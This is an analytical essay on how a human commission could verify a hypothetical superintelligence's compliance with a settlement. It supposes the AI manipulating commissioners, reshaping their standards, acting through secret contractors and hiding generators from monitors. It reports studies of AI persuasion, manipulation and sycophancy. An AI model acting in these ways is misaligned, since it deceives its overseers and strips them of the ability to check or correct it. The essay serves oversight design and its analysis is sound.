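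Fixed historical baselines make slow change visible. If a commission compared each year with the one before and accepted a 2% fall each time, only about 55% of the original level would be left after 30 years, though no report would have shown an alarming drop. The clause on water and hospital beds avoids this by comparing every year with the first. The commission also needs only an old record and a new measurement, so it doesn't have to estimate what would have happened otherwise. But a fixed baseline can become obsolete. A clause that guaranteed the 1990 number of telephone boxes would now protect nobody. Humans might also want some changes that the baseline rules out, and each revision they agreed to would give the AI a chance to negotiate a lower standard.

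### Making the AI explain

Making the AI explain apparent violations is the most useful remedy against deniable ones. If a robot entered a school contrary to the agreement, the AI would have to show that it hadn't sent the robot, rather than the commission having to prove that it had. Any unexplained departure from the terms would count as a breach. Maass similarly recommends holding states responsible for the acts of third parties they sponsor. Under such a rule, the AI would gain nothing by acting through a contractor it secretly controlled.

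At Tokai, the burden of explanation was partly on the plant's operator, and the investigation accounted for 147 of the 206 kilograms. It succeeded because inspectors could physically check the explanations, for example by sampling a waste tank or aiming a neutron detector at a discarded tube. If the AI attributed a fall in workers' share of income to a change in consumer tastes, the commission would have nothing to sample, and a superintelligence could supply a plausible explanation of that kind for almost anything. The rule would therefore have to accept only explanations that humans can check by themselves. As with the clause on water, an honest AI would then sometimes be held responsible for events it hadn't caused.

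Whichever remedy the commission uses, its responses need to be as small as the violations. In 1945 French troops occupied part of northern Italy against Allied plans. Rather than fight them, President Truman told General de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until the troops left, and Schelling reports that the message brought results. The commission could delay the next stage of territory by a month for each entry in the ledger. This lowers r in Maass's inequality, making it worthwhile to respond to a single slice.

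Even with these measures, the commission couldn't check a term like "human influence shall not decline". It could check a narrower term about what humans can still do without the AI. The agreement might require every listed hospital to run for one week a year without the AI's software, and every listed court to decide a month's cases without its advice. If a hospital couldn't get through the week, the commission would know that humans there had become dependent on the AI, whatever the cause, and wouldn't need to estimate what would have happened without it. The town could then train more nurses while it still had people who could teach them.

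But patients would get worse care during the test week than in any other, and the gap would widen as the AI improved. The pressures that Kulveit and colleagues describe would work against the drill too. After some years, hospital managers, patients' families and ministers would all have good reasons to shorten it, first to five days and then to three.

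## Checking whether the people who verify are being manipulated

Suppose the AI tells the commission that the hospitals' week without its software causes deaths, and the commission votes to cut the week to three days. The commissioners may have voted that way because the AI was right, or because it had spent a year flattering them, frightening them and choosing which facts they saw. In either case, each commissioner would sincerely say that she had weighed the evidence and changed her mind.

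A person decides what the meters, proofs and readings of the AI's mind mean, so the commission has to check her judgement too, and it can't do that by asking her.

### Good reasons and other influences

Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion, which gives someone good reasons, and from coercion, which leaves them no real choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) describes three main ways of defining manipulation, none of which fits every case.

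Some philosophers think manipulation bypasses reason, often because the target doesn't notice it. For example, some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation if the surgeon says 90% survive it than if he says 10% die. But nagging is hard to miss, and most people would still call it manipulative. Other philosophers define manipulation as trickery that leaves someone with a false belief or an unfitting emotion, as when Iago makes Othello jealous. Nagging doesn't fit that definition either, since a teenager who nags for a phone deceives nobody. Nagging does fit a third view, that manipulation is pressure too weak to count as coercion, but Iago's lies don't.

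Many definitions also require the manipulator to intend the effect. The commission can't read intentions, and an AI could manipulate people without planning to if its training rewarded it for winning their approval. Christiano thinks current training methods already produce models that sometimes manipulate people to get high scores.

A more useful test for the commission is whether the influence would have worked just as well if its conclusion had been false. The philosopher Moti Gorin similarly defines manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons, though the commission can ignore whether the failure is deliberate. Flattery and nagging fail the test because they work for false conclusions as well as true ones. A valid proof passes because nobody can give a valid proof of a false claim. The test is stricter than the ordinary meaning of manipulation, since a smart suit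 at a job interview would also fail, but the commission can do without that kind of influence. The test helps less with questions of value, such as how much decline in care is acceptable during a drill, because people may not agree on what a true answer would be.

As with the agreement of Goldman's second expert, a commissioner's acceptance of an explanation is evidence that it is true only if she accepts true explanations more often than false ones. If she accepts 90% of true explanations and 80% of false ones, her acceptance should raise the probability that an explanation is true from 50% to only 53%. If she accepted just 10% of false ones, her acceptance should raise it to 90%. She would feel equally convinced in both cases, so the commission has to learn how often she accepts false explanations from something other than her own report.

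### How well AI persuades people now

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), from Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports the largest comparison of AI and expert human persuaders, with four experiments, 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human for a median of 14 minutes without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

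Compared with the control group, the AI moved opinion by about 13 points, randomly chosen people by 4.7 and professional canvassers by 6.9. The 56 elite debaters, who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, moved it by 8.3 points. They had chosen the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and could win up to £1,000. Of these debaters, 43 returned after spending eight hours with a tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their place, but they did not improve significantly.

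In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and the AI increased it by 21 pence.

The findings about accuracy matter more to the commission. Conversations with more checkable claims were more persuasive, and the number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the number of all checkable claims. People's sense that a partner had lied had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of its claims that were false. People felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. Much of this influence would fail the commission's test. But these were paid volunteers with no reason to check anything, and a commissioner with a staff of researchers should be better at catching false claims.

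Most of the effect faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again in September 2026, usually ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect on those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. Nobody knows whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase the effect, which matters because an AI that briefed a commissioner every morning would have many chances to repeat its arguments.

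Persuasion experiments don't separate good arguments from manipulative tactics. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to do this in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), a study of 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. They gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy or steering people towards a risky investment. They told some copies to use tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt, and told others with the same goal not to deceive. A comparison group read one-sided information cards.

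In the policy discussions, 30.3% of replies from the copies with manipulative instructions contained a manipulative tactic, compared with 8.8% from the others. Both kinds of copy changed more minds than the cards did, but the difference between the two kinds was not significant. Across the whole study, the frequency of manipulative tactics didn't reliably predict success. Counting suspicious phrases in transcripts therefore couldn't show the commission whether the AI had swayed its members. Results in India also differed from those in Britain and the United States, so a test on one population may reveal little about another.

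More capable models may manipulate more. *CogManip* (2026) tested 13 models in long conversations, and four of the five most capable models had the highest manipulation scores. The fifth, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, scored much lower, which suggests that training can produce a highly capable model that manipulates less.

### Influence that people enjoy

Experiments give an AI a goal, but people can also come away with false beliefs in ordinary use, when it may have none. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They found a severe risk that the conversation would distort the user's picture of reality in 0.076% of them. In 0.048%, about one in 2,000, there were signs that this had happened, such as a user acting on a conspiracy theory that Claude had endorsed. They consider the second figure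 a likely minimum, since people who never realise they were misled don't come back to say so.

Claude most often agreed enthusiastically with what the user already believed, in some cases for dozens of messages, and rarely invented anything. In a separate set of conversations that users rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of this kind got more approval than average.

OpenAI had a similar experience in April 2025, when it released an update that made its GPT-4o model flatter users and withdrew it within days. The company later explained that its automated tests had looked good and trial users had liked the new version, though a few expert testers had said it felt slightly off. A commission that judged the AI's briefings by how useful its members found them would be relying on the same kind of evidence that misled OpenAI.

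### Manipulation in developers' safety rules

AI companies publish frameworks describing which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. Google DeepMind (2025) announced a threshold for harmful manipulation that September. Under the current version of its framework, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", so that severe, large-scale harm could reasonably follow. Google tests for this before releasing a new leading model and sets lower "alert thresholds" that should give it warning. It calls the manipulation threshold exploratory and says it may change substantially.

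Other developers disagree about whether to track this risk. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) includes persuasion and manipulation among seven areas of risk. OpenAI listed persuasion among the severe risks it tracked in 2023 and removed it in April 2025. The European Union's AI Act prohibits certain manipulative techniques only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Akbulut and colleagues argue that developers should also test for manipulation that fails, because even then it harms people by attacking their ability to decide.

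None of these rules covers the commission's work. Google classes manipulation as misuse, meaning a person using the model to sway other people. A separate threshold, for "stealth and situational awareness", covers whether the model could get round the people overseeing it, but doesn't specifically measure the model's effect on their judgement. Google also counts only the harm added "relative to a baseline without generative AI", and that baseline is becoming harder to observe.

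### People the AI has not reached

The most direct way to measure the AI's influence is to compare people it has reached with people it hasn't. The commission could pick people at random to have no contact with the AI, then ask everyone whether they support a shorter drill. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares who say yes in the two groups, the number of people needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

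Using 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and using 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If the AI has raised support from 50% to 52%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.4996 / 0.0004, or about 9,800 people in each group. With 1,000 in each, the commission would miss the shift about six times in seven, even though two points could decide a close vote.

Recording people's opinions beforehand means the comparison needs fewer people, about 3,500 in each group if their earlier and later answers have a correlation of 0.8. The method still suits voters much better than commissioners, because comparing two panels of 20 people would reliably reveal only a shift of about 44 points or more.

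The comparison also depends on the unexposed group staying unexposed, but its members would read newspapers that the AI had helped write and talk to relatives who used it every day. If half of them were in effect exposed, a 2-point influence would show up as a 1-point difference.

| Share of the "unexposed" group that the AI has reached | Difference the survey can find | People needed in each group |
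|---|---|---|
| None | 2 points | 9,800 |
| Half | 1 point | 39,000 |
| Three quarters | 0.5 points | 157,000 |
| Nine tenths | 0.2 points | 980,000 |
| Everyone | 0 | No number is enough |

Once the AI has reached everyone, both groups have shifted equally, and the survey shows no difference however far opinion has moved. People who avoid AI by choice, such as members of a strict religious community, are a poor substitute because their opinions probably differed from the start. The homes and schools listed in the settlement would make a good unexposed group if the AI stayed out of them, but the commission would be assuming the compliance it was trying to check.

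A difference between the groups also doesn't show manipulation. If the AI had told people something true and important about hospitals, the exposed group's views would have shifted too. To tell manipulation from honest persuasion, the commission would have to check whether the AI's influence made people more accurate.

### Testing whether influence makes people more accurate

One way to check is to score forecasts. Suppose 20 hospitals are about to run the drill. Commissioners who attended the AI's briefing give each hospital a 95% chance of getting through the week, and those who didn't attend give it 70%. The usual measure, the Brier score, squares the gap between each forecast and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure) and averages the squares, so a lower score is better. If 19 hospitals succeed, the briefed commissioners score 0.05 and the others 0.11, which suggests the briefing informed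 them. If only 14 succeed, the briefed commissioners score 0.27 and the others 0.21, which suggests it misled them.

Like any track record, these scores cover only what people can later check. The AI could also make the forecasts come true. An AI that ran the hospitals for the other 51 weeks of the year could make sure they were well stocked before the drill.

The commission can also have one panel judge suspicious incidents from the photographs, meter readings and samples alone, and have another panel read the AI's explanations as well. Suppose that 200 incidents occur in a year. The first panel clears 160, and the second clears the same 160 and 30 more. Inspectors then investigate those 30 on the ground. If 28 prove innocent, the explanations were mostly good. If 15 prove to be violations, the AI persuaded the second panel to clear incidents that the first panel had rightly flagged.

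This is close to testing whether the influence works equally well for false conclusions. But inspectors must be able to settle the disputed cases, which would be easier for a machine in a courthouse than for a plan to sway an election. The panel that gets no explanations would also be no help if the AI had shaped the photographs and readings themselves. The commission shouldn't rely on that panel alone either, because it might condemn a harmless telescope that nobody had explained to it.

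Writing down beliefs and criteria in advance guards against unnoticed changes in them. People tend to remember their past opinions as closer to their present ones than they were, so a commissioner whose standards had drifted might believe she had always held her current ones. Before each year's briefing, she could write down what she would count as a violation and what would justify a shorter drill, and seal the paper in an envelope. If she later voted for a shorter drill when none of her conditions had been met, her colleagues could ask her why.

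She might have a good answer, since people should change their criteria when they learn something. The record shows that her view changed but not why. The commission could at least apply new criteria only from the following year, so that nobody could change a rule to excuse an incident already under review. The record would not protect against manipulation if the AI had influenced her before she wrote it.

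### Limiting contact with the AI

The commission could also try to prevent the AI's influence from building up. Since 2002, American law has required the partner in charge of a large company's audit to hand over the client after five years, partly because long familiarity makes auditors less sceptical. Commissioners could likewise serve short terms, with a gap between their last contact with the AI and their vote. Hackenburg and colleagues' figures suggest that waiting ten months would remove about 85% of the effect of a single conversation.

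Rotation also makes it possible to test for manipulation by having new and long-serving commissioners judge the same old cases without knowing the earlier verdicts. If the long-serving commissioners cleared far more cases, either experience had taught them something or the AI had worn down their standards, and reinvestigating a few cases might show which. But each rotation replaces someone who knows the AI's habits with someone who doesn't, and the newcomers may have grown up reading what the AI wrote.

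Limiting the AI's messages is the only one of these measures that researchers have tested directly against AI persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly 50 words a message and made it wait about 90 seconds before replying, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. It lost its advantage over the coached debaters but was still about as persuasive as they were, and they moved opinion by nearly 10 points.

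The commission could narrow the channel further by accepting only numbers and short factual claims, and having its staff check every claim before a commissioner read it. This would filter out falsehoods but not a misleading selection of truths. It would also stop an honest AI from explaining anything complicated, and it would expose the staff to the messages first. The experiment tested only models available up to spring 2026, and a superintelligence might do much more with 50 words.

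### Standards the AI may have shaped

All of these procedures need somebody to decide what counts as a good reason or a fair survey question. Suppose the AI has spent twenty years helping to write schoolbooks, newspapers and works of philosophy. The commissioners might then judge its influence by standards it had given them and find nothing wrong. The members of any panel appointed to examine those standards would have read the same books, and so would the members of any panel appointed to examine the first panel.

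An AI could make much of its own conduct acceptable by definition without teaching its verifiers anything outrageous. Some definitions describe manipulation as interference with a person's response to reasons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these definitions have to specify which reasons they mean, since reasons can be moral or self-interested, and objective or dependent on what the person believes. Philosophers haven't settled which reasons count, so the AI could steer its verifiers towards a convenient answer.

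Current research already has a mild version of this problem, because AI models do much of the judging. Akbulut and colleagues used a language model to find manipulative tactics in transcripts, and Sharma and colleagues used Claude to classify conversations with Claude. Both teams checked these judgements against human ones, and in the Claude study more than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one severity level of the human rating. Human judgements are a reasonable check today because most of the people making them formed their standards before such models existed. That will be less true of people who grow up with AI.

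Some influence on the commissioners' standards is unavoidable, but that doesn't make it safe for an interested party to choose those standards. A common reply is that everyone's standards come from parents, teachers, advertisements and so on, so influence from an AI is nothing special. The encyclopedia gives a counterexample to a similar argument. A passenger on a crowded train can't avoid bumping into people, but that doesn't excuse him for deliberately bumping a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes.

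A better reply is that manipulation usually leaves most of a person's beliefs and desires intact. Philosophers distinguish this ordinary manipulation from "global" manipulation, which reprograms all or most of them. Victims of ordinary manipulation keep other beliefs that can expose the false ones, and people do sometimes notice. Some users in the Claude study sent messages the AI had written for them and regretted it afterwards, saying things like "it wasn't me". The regress is complete only if the AI has shaped every standard people could use to question their other beliefs. No present system comes near that, but nobody can rule out that a superintelligence could do it over decades.

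Standards written down before the AI had any influence offer further protection. The commission could keep criteria, survey answers and human-labelled transcripts from the settlement's first years, on paper and in several countries, and ask later panels to apply them. The AI might still have influenced how those panels interpret the old wording. The panels would also find some of the old criteria foolish, and they might be right.

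The regress matters much less for the resource limit, because a thermometer in a river gives the same reading whatever the person holding it thinks counts as a good reason. But a panel checking the promise not to steer the listed places would have to decide, twenty years later, whether parents who wanted the AI in their children's school had been steered into wanting it. By then, the AI would probably have helped educate both the parents and the panel.

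## Judging the evidence when it is ambiguous

Even commissioners whom the AI had not influenced could disagree about what they had found. Suppose a satellite shows a warm hillside where the register lists no power station. The reading might come from a buried generator, a hot spring or a faulty sensor. The commission has to estimate how likely a violation is and then decide whether that is likely enough to act on.

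### What an alarm is worth

Suppose there is a 1% chance in any year that the AI is running a hidden generator. The satellites raise an alarm in 90% of years with a hidden generator and 5% of years without one. In 10,000 years, the AI would run a hidden generator in 100, and the satellites would raise an alarm in 90 of those. They would also raise a false alarm in 495 of the other 9,900 years. Only 90 of the 585 alarms would be correct, so an alarm means about a 15% chance of a violation. The 9,415 years without an alarm include 10 with a hidden generator, so the chance of a violation in a year without an alarm is about 0.1%.

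Most alarms are false, even though the satellites are quite accurate, because years without a violation are far more common than years with one. The probability of a violation after an alarm therefore depends heavily on the prior, the probability the commission gave to a violation before it saw the evidence.

| Prior | Chance of a violation after an alarm | Chance of a violation after silence |
|---|---|---|
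| 0.1% | 2% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 15% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 67% | 1% |
| 50% | 95% | 10% |

Nobody has a record of past superintelligences from which to estimate the prior probability of a violation. A commissioner who starts with an estimate of 0.1% and one who starts with 10% could both reason correctly from the same alarm and reach opposite conclusions. A second alarm, from an independent instrument with the same error rates, would raise their estimates to 24% and 97%.

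### When to act

Let p be the probability of a violation, F the harm of a false accusation, which might end a settlement that was working, and M the harm of missing a real violation. If the commission accuses the AI, the expected harm is (1 − p) × F. If it does nothing, the expected harm is p × M. It should therefore accuse when

p > F / (F + M).

If missing a violation is 20 times worse than making a false accusation, a response is justified when the probability of a violation exceeds 1/21, or about 5%, so a 15% chance is enough. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, and a 15% chance is not enough.

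The rule assumes that accusing a guilty AI prevents the harm. If the human response would work only one time in ten, only a tenth of M counts, because the commission would suffer the rest even if it made the accusation. A miss that is 20 times worse than a false accusation then counts as only twice as bad, so the threshold rises to 33% and a 15% probability of guilt no longer justifies an accusation. Humans with little leverage should therefore accuse less often, even though they are in more danger.

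The commission could also demand access to the hillside, a step between accusing the AI and ignoring the alarm. Suppose a visit does 5% as much harm as wrongly ending the settlement, finds a hidden generator 80% of the time if there is one, and never finds one that isn't there. In the table, one unit of harm is the harm of wrongly ending the settlement.

| Response to a 15% chance of a violation | Expected harm if a miss is equally bad | Expected harm if a miss is 20 times worse |
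|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.15 | 3.1 |
| End the settlement | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Demand a visit, and end the settlement only if inspectors find a generator | 0.08 | 0.67 |

The visit is the best choice in both columns, because it does little harm if the AI is innocent and it produces new evidence. If inspectors find nothing, the chance of a violation falls to 3.5%. But the visit has to happen soon enough to leave time for a response.

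Suspending a stage of territory likewise requires less certainty than ending the settlement. If wrongly ending the settlement and missing a violation do equal harm, ending it is justified only when the probability of a violation is above 50%. If a wrongful suspension does 5% as much harm, and a justified one prevents half the harm of a missed violation, the threshold for suspension is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.5), or about 9%.

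### Yellow rain

These calculations need error rates, and investigators don't always know theirs. In September 1981 the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, accused the Soviet Union of supplying fungal poisons called trichothecenes for use against rebels in Laos and Cambodia. Hmong refugees from the Laotian highlands had described a yellow liquid that fell like rain and made people vomit blood. If Haig was right, the Soviet Union had broken the Biological Weapons Convention.

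In January 1982 a British government scientist saw under a microscope that a sample of the yellow material was mainly pollen. American officials replied that the pollen helped keep the poison in victims' lungs, and one analyst called the result a "very clever, clever mixture". Thomas Seeley, a Yale zoologist, heard a description of the spots and said they were bee droppings. In 1984 he went to Thailand with a Thai bee expert and the Harvard biochemist Matthew Meselson. They watched wild honeybees, flying almost too high to see, cover an acre or more with yellow spots in a few minutes.

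*The Yellow Rain Affair* (Meselson and Robinson, 2008) describes flaws in the rest of the evidence. The Army's interpreters had picked only refugees who said they had witnessed attacks. When a later American team questioned some of them again, a man who had claimed to have seen six deaths said he had only heard about them. Nearly all the findings of poison came from one university laboratory, which had previously handled much larger amounts of the same substances. The Army's own laboratory tested 251 environmental samples and found no poison.

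The university laboratory had found trichothecenes in nearly 40% of about 80 blood and urine samples from alleged victims. But in a 1987 report, the Army's medical intelligence centre counted 24 positive results among 146 people tested for comparison, or 16%. If every alleged victim had been attacked, a positive result would multiply the odds of an attack by about 2.4. The satellite alarm in the example multiplies the odds by 18.

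Meselson and Robinson conclude that nobody used chemical or biological weapons there except riot-control agents such as tear gas. Tucker (2001), in *The “Yellow Rain” Controversy*, is more cautious and thinks some unidentified chemical may have been involved. He relays the accusers' argument that refugees reported attacks only where communist forces were fighting rebels, and that the poisons can disappear from a leaf in less than a week. This decay could explain why later laboratories found nothing, but it isn't evidence that the poisons were ever present. The specific charge against the Soviet Union is therefore very weak, though the American government had still not withdrawn it when Tucker wrote.

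The commission could avoid some of these mistakes by using the same methods to test places it does not suspect, so that it knows how often it raises false alarms. It would also have to be willing to accept an explanation that sounds ridiculous. The bee theory deserved belief because people could go to Thailand and watch the bees.

### The quarrel over Soviet compliance

Yellow rain was one of many Soviet violations that American officials alleged in the 1980s. Dewey (1987), in the Heritage Foundation paper *The Verification Issue*, called the record of Soviet violations clear and complained that analysts were reluctant to call anything a violation without categorical proof. Krass, in his 1985 SIPRI study, cited a Federation of American Scientists analysis that found few, if any, of the alleged violations could be proven. Both sides could point to cases that supported them, and the accusers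 were right about the radar near Krasnoyarsk.

The United States was probably wrong to accuse the Soviet Union of breaking the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. American scientists estimated the size of Soviet tests from the strength of the seismic waves. The rock under the Soviet test site carried these waves better than the rock in Nevada, so the same explosion looked bigger. A Soviet test estimated at 200 kilotons with a small correction for this difference might be estimated at 130 with a larger one.

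According to Hafemeister, in 1987 the State Department, the Energy Department and the CIA thought the Soviet Union had probably kept to the limit, while the arms control agency, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the defence secretary's office thought it had probably broken it. President Reagan broke the tie by charging a "likely" violation. President Bush reversed the finding in 1990, after American instruments at the Soviet site measured an explosion directly. Hafemeister, who worked on the question at the State Department, thinks politics influenced the earlier finding and the correction in use was much too low.

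Krass explains how such differences can arise inside one government. Junior analysts report anything suspicious, because missing a signal is the worst mistake they can make. Their superiors, who don't want to bother ministers with weak reports, pass on mainly what fits the prevailing view. He thinks this is why officials screened out ambiguous evidence in the 1970s but reported it as violations under Reagan. Some analysts propose appointing a team to argue against the prevailing view, but Krass warns that political pressure can corrupt the team too. The commission could at least make each member write down a prior before seeing the year's evidence. It would then be easier to tell whether members disagreed about the evidence or had started with different views of the AI.

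### Who should decide

The United States and the Soviet Union created the Standing Consultative Commission as part of the SALT agreements. Diplomats, military officers, intelligence staff and technical staff met in private at least twice a year to discuss ambiguous conduct. Krass thinks that the commission worked quite well in the 1970s and that a government will correct a subordinate's mistake more readily if nobody has accused it in public. Dewey says the commission produced "minimal results". It made little progress on the encrypted missile signals because the Soviet side asked which data the Americans needed, and answering would have revealed how American monitoring worked.

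A superintelligence could ask the same question. It would also be arguing in private with people less capable than itself, and no outsider could point out their mistakes. A consultative body would therefore need to take explanations in writing, consider only claims that inspectors could test, and later publish the exchange. It would need to set a deadline, after which any finding the AI had not explained would stand.

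A challenge inspection lets a party send inspectors at short notice to a place it chooses, so someone has to know which place to inspect. Ifft notes that governments have rarely used these inspections and wants people to see them as a way to resolve doubts, not necessarily as accusations. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a requested inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the governing council's members vote against it within 12 hours. This rule would suit the commission, because the AI would have to persuade three quarters of the members to block an inspection, rather than the half it would need if each inspection required a majority in favour. The inspectors should also look at the site before they hear the AI's explanation.

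Tucker recommends an independent body of trained investigators that is shielded from political pressure and uses methods agreed in advance. If the AI argues better than the investigators, their best protection would be to ask questions whose answers argument can't change. They could write down which results would count as a violation, then send two laboratories 20 unmarked bottles of river water, ten of them from rivers that nobody suspects. The AI could still dispute what a positive result meant.

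A political authority can act on a verdict, which technical bodies usually can't. Between states, that authority is sometimes the UN Security Council, and Roberts (2001) thinks that enforcing treaties is becoming essential to the major powers' special status there. Any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution, so an AI facing a similar council would need to win over only one of them to block action against it. A political authority can also choose to overlook violations. The Rush-Bagot agreement of 1818 allowed the United States and British Canada to each keep one small armed ship on each of the Great Lakes. Krass points out that it survived for more than 165 years even though both sides broke it repeatedly. Overlooking the violations worked because relations became friendly and each side could judge the other's intentions fairly well. Humans couldn't judge a superintelligence's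 intentions that well.

It is probably best to divide the work. Inspections would follow automatically from a request, and a technical body would state the probability of a violation. A political authority would announce beforehand how much worse it considered a missed violation than a false accusation. If it said that a miss was 20 times worse and then ignored a 40% probability of a violation, everyone could see that it had broken its own rule.

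### Who has to prove what

Courts use different thresholds for different decisions. A civil court that decides on the balance of probabilities uses 50%, which treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. The English jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%.

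Tucker suggests a similar scale for treaties. The civil standard may be enough for an expression of concern or a challenge inspection, while punitive sanctions should need something close to the criminal standard. Tucker is right that the burden of proof should rise with the severity of the response, but by the calculation above, the civil standard's 50% threshold is far too high for an inspection. A visit that has little downside is worthwhile when the probability of a violation is about 6%, even if a miss is no worse than a false accusation.

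Douglas Feith, a lawyer and former Reagan official, defended the yellow rain charge by saying that "the world is not a courtroom" and arguing that strict standards of proof would let violators go unpunished. Meselson and his colleagues, who opposed the charge, faced the problem of proving a negative. Krass wants a presumption of innocence in any compliance process, which makes sense when a missed violation is survivable. A superintelligence might not give humans a chance to recover from a missed violation, so it should bear more of the burden of proof.

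An innocent party can fail to prove its innocence, as Iraq did after secretly destroying weapons. If the commission ended the settlement every time an alarm had a 15% chance of indicating a real violation, it would be wrong about 85% of the time. The AI should therefore have to explain an anomaly to avoid an inspection or a suspension, but the commission should need much stronger evidence to end the settlement.

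### Refusals and silence

A refusal of access is evidence of a violation only if a guilty AI is more likely to refuse than an innocent one. If a guilty AI would refuse 60% of the time and an innocent one 10%, a refusal raises the chance of a violation from 15% to 51%. If the innocent AI would instead refuse half the time because it feared attack, the chance rises only to 17%.

Laos and Vietnam refused to let UN experts visit the sites of alleged yellow rain attacks. The experts had to rely on interviews with refugees and reported in 1982 that they could neither prove the allegations nor disregard the circumstantial evidence. The refusals looked like guilt, but both governments had other reasons to hide the brutal war they were fighting. The settlement should therefore make refusal a violation, with a fixed penalty such as a suspended stage, so that the commission doesn't have to guess the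 motive. It should treat a long delay the same way, because evidence can decay while the parties argue. In return, the AI would need a way to protect legitimate secrets, such as covering unrelated equipment during a visit.

A party that nobody accuses may be complying, or it may be hiding its violations well. In late 1983 American officials reported a sharp fall in yellow rain attacks and credited American pressure on the Soviet Union. Meselson and his colleagues replied that reports would also have fallen if there had never been any attacks. Governments may also stay silent about what they know. According to Tucker, most of the countries that investigated yellow rain published no findings, partly because they feared damaging arms control.

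Finding no violations is also reassuring only if the instruments would have detected one. The commission could test them by secretly hiding its own generators and counting how many the analysts found. In 2015, undercover American investigators reportedly got banned items past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. The AI would probably hide things better than the commission's staff, so the real detection rate would be lower than the measured one. The commission also can't run a realistic test of its election monitors without secretly trying to sway voters.
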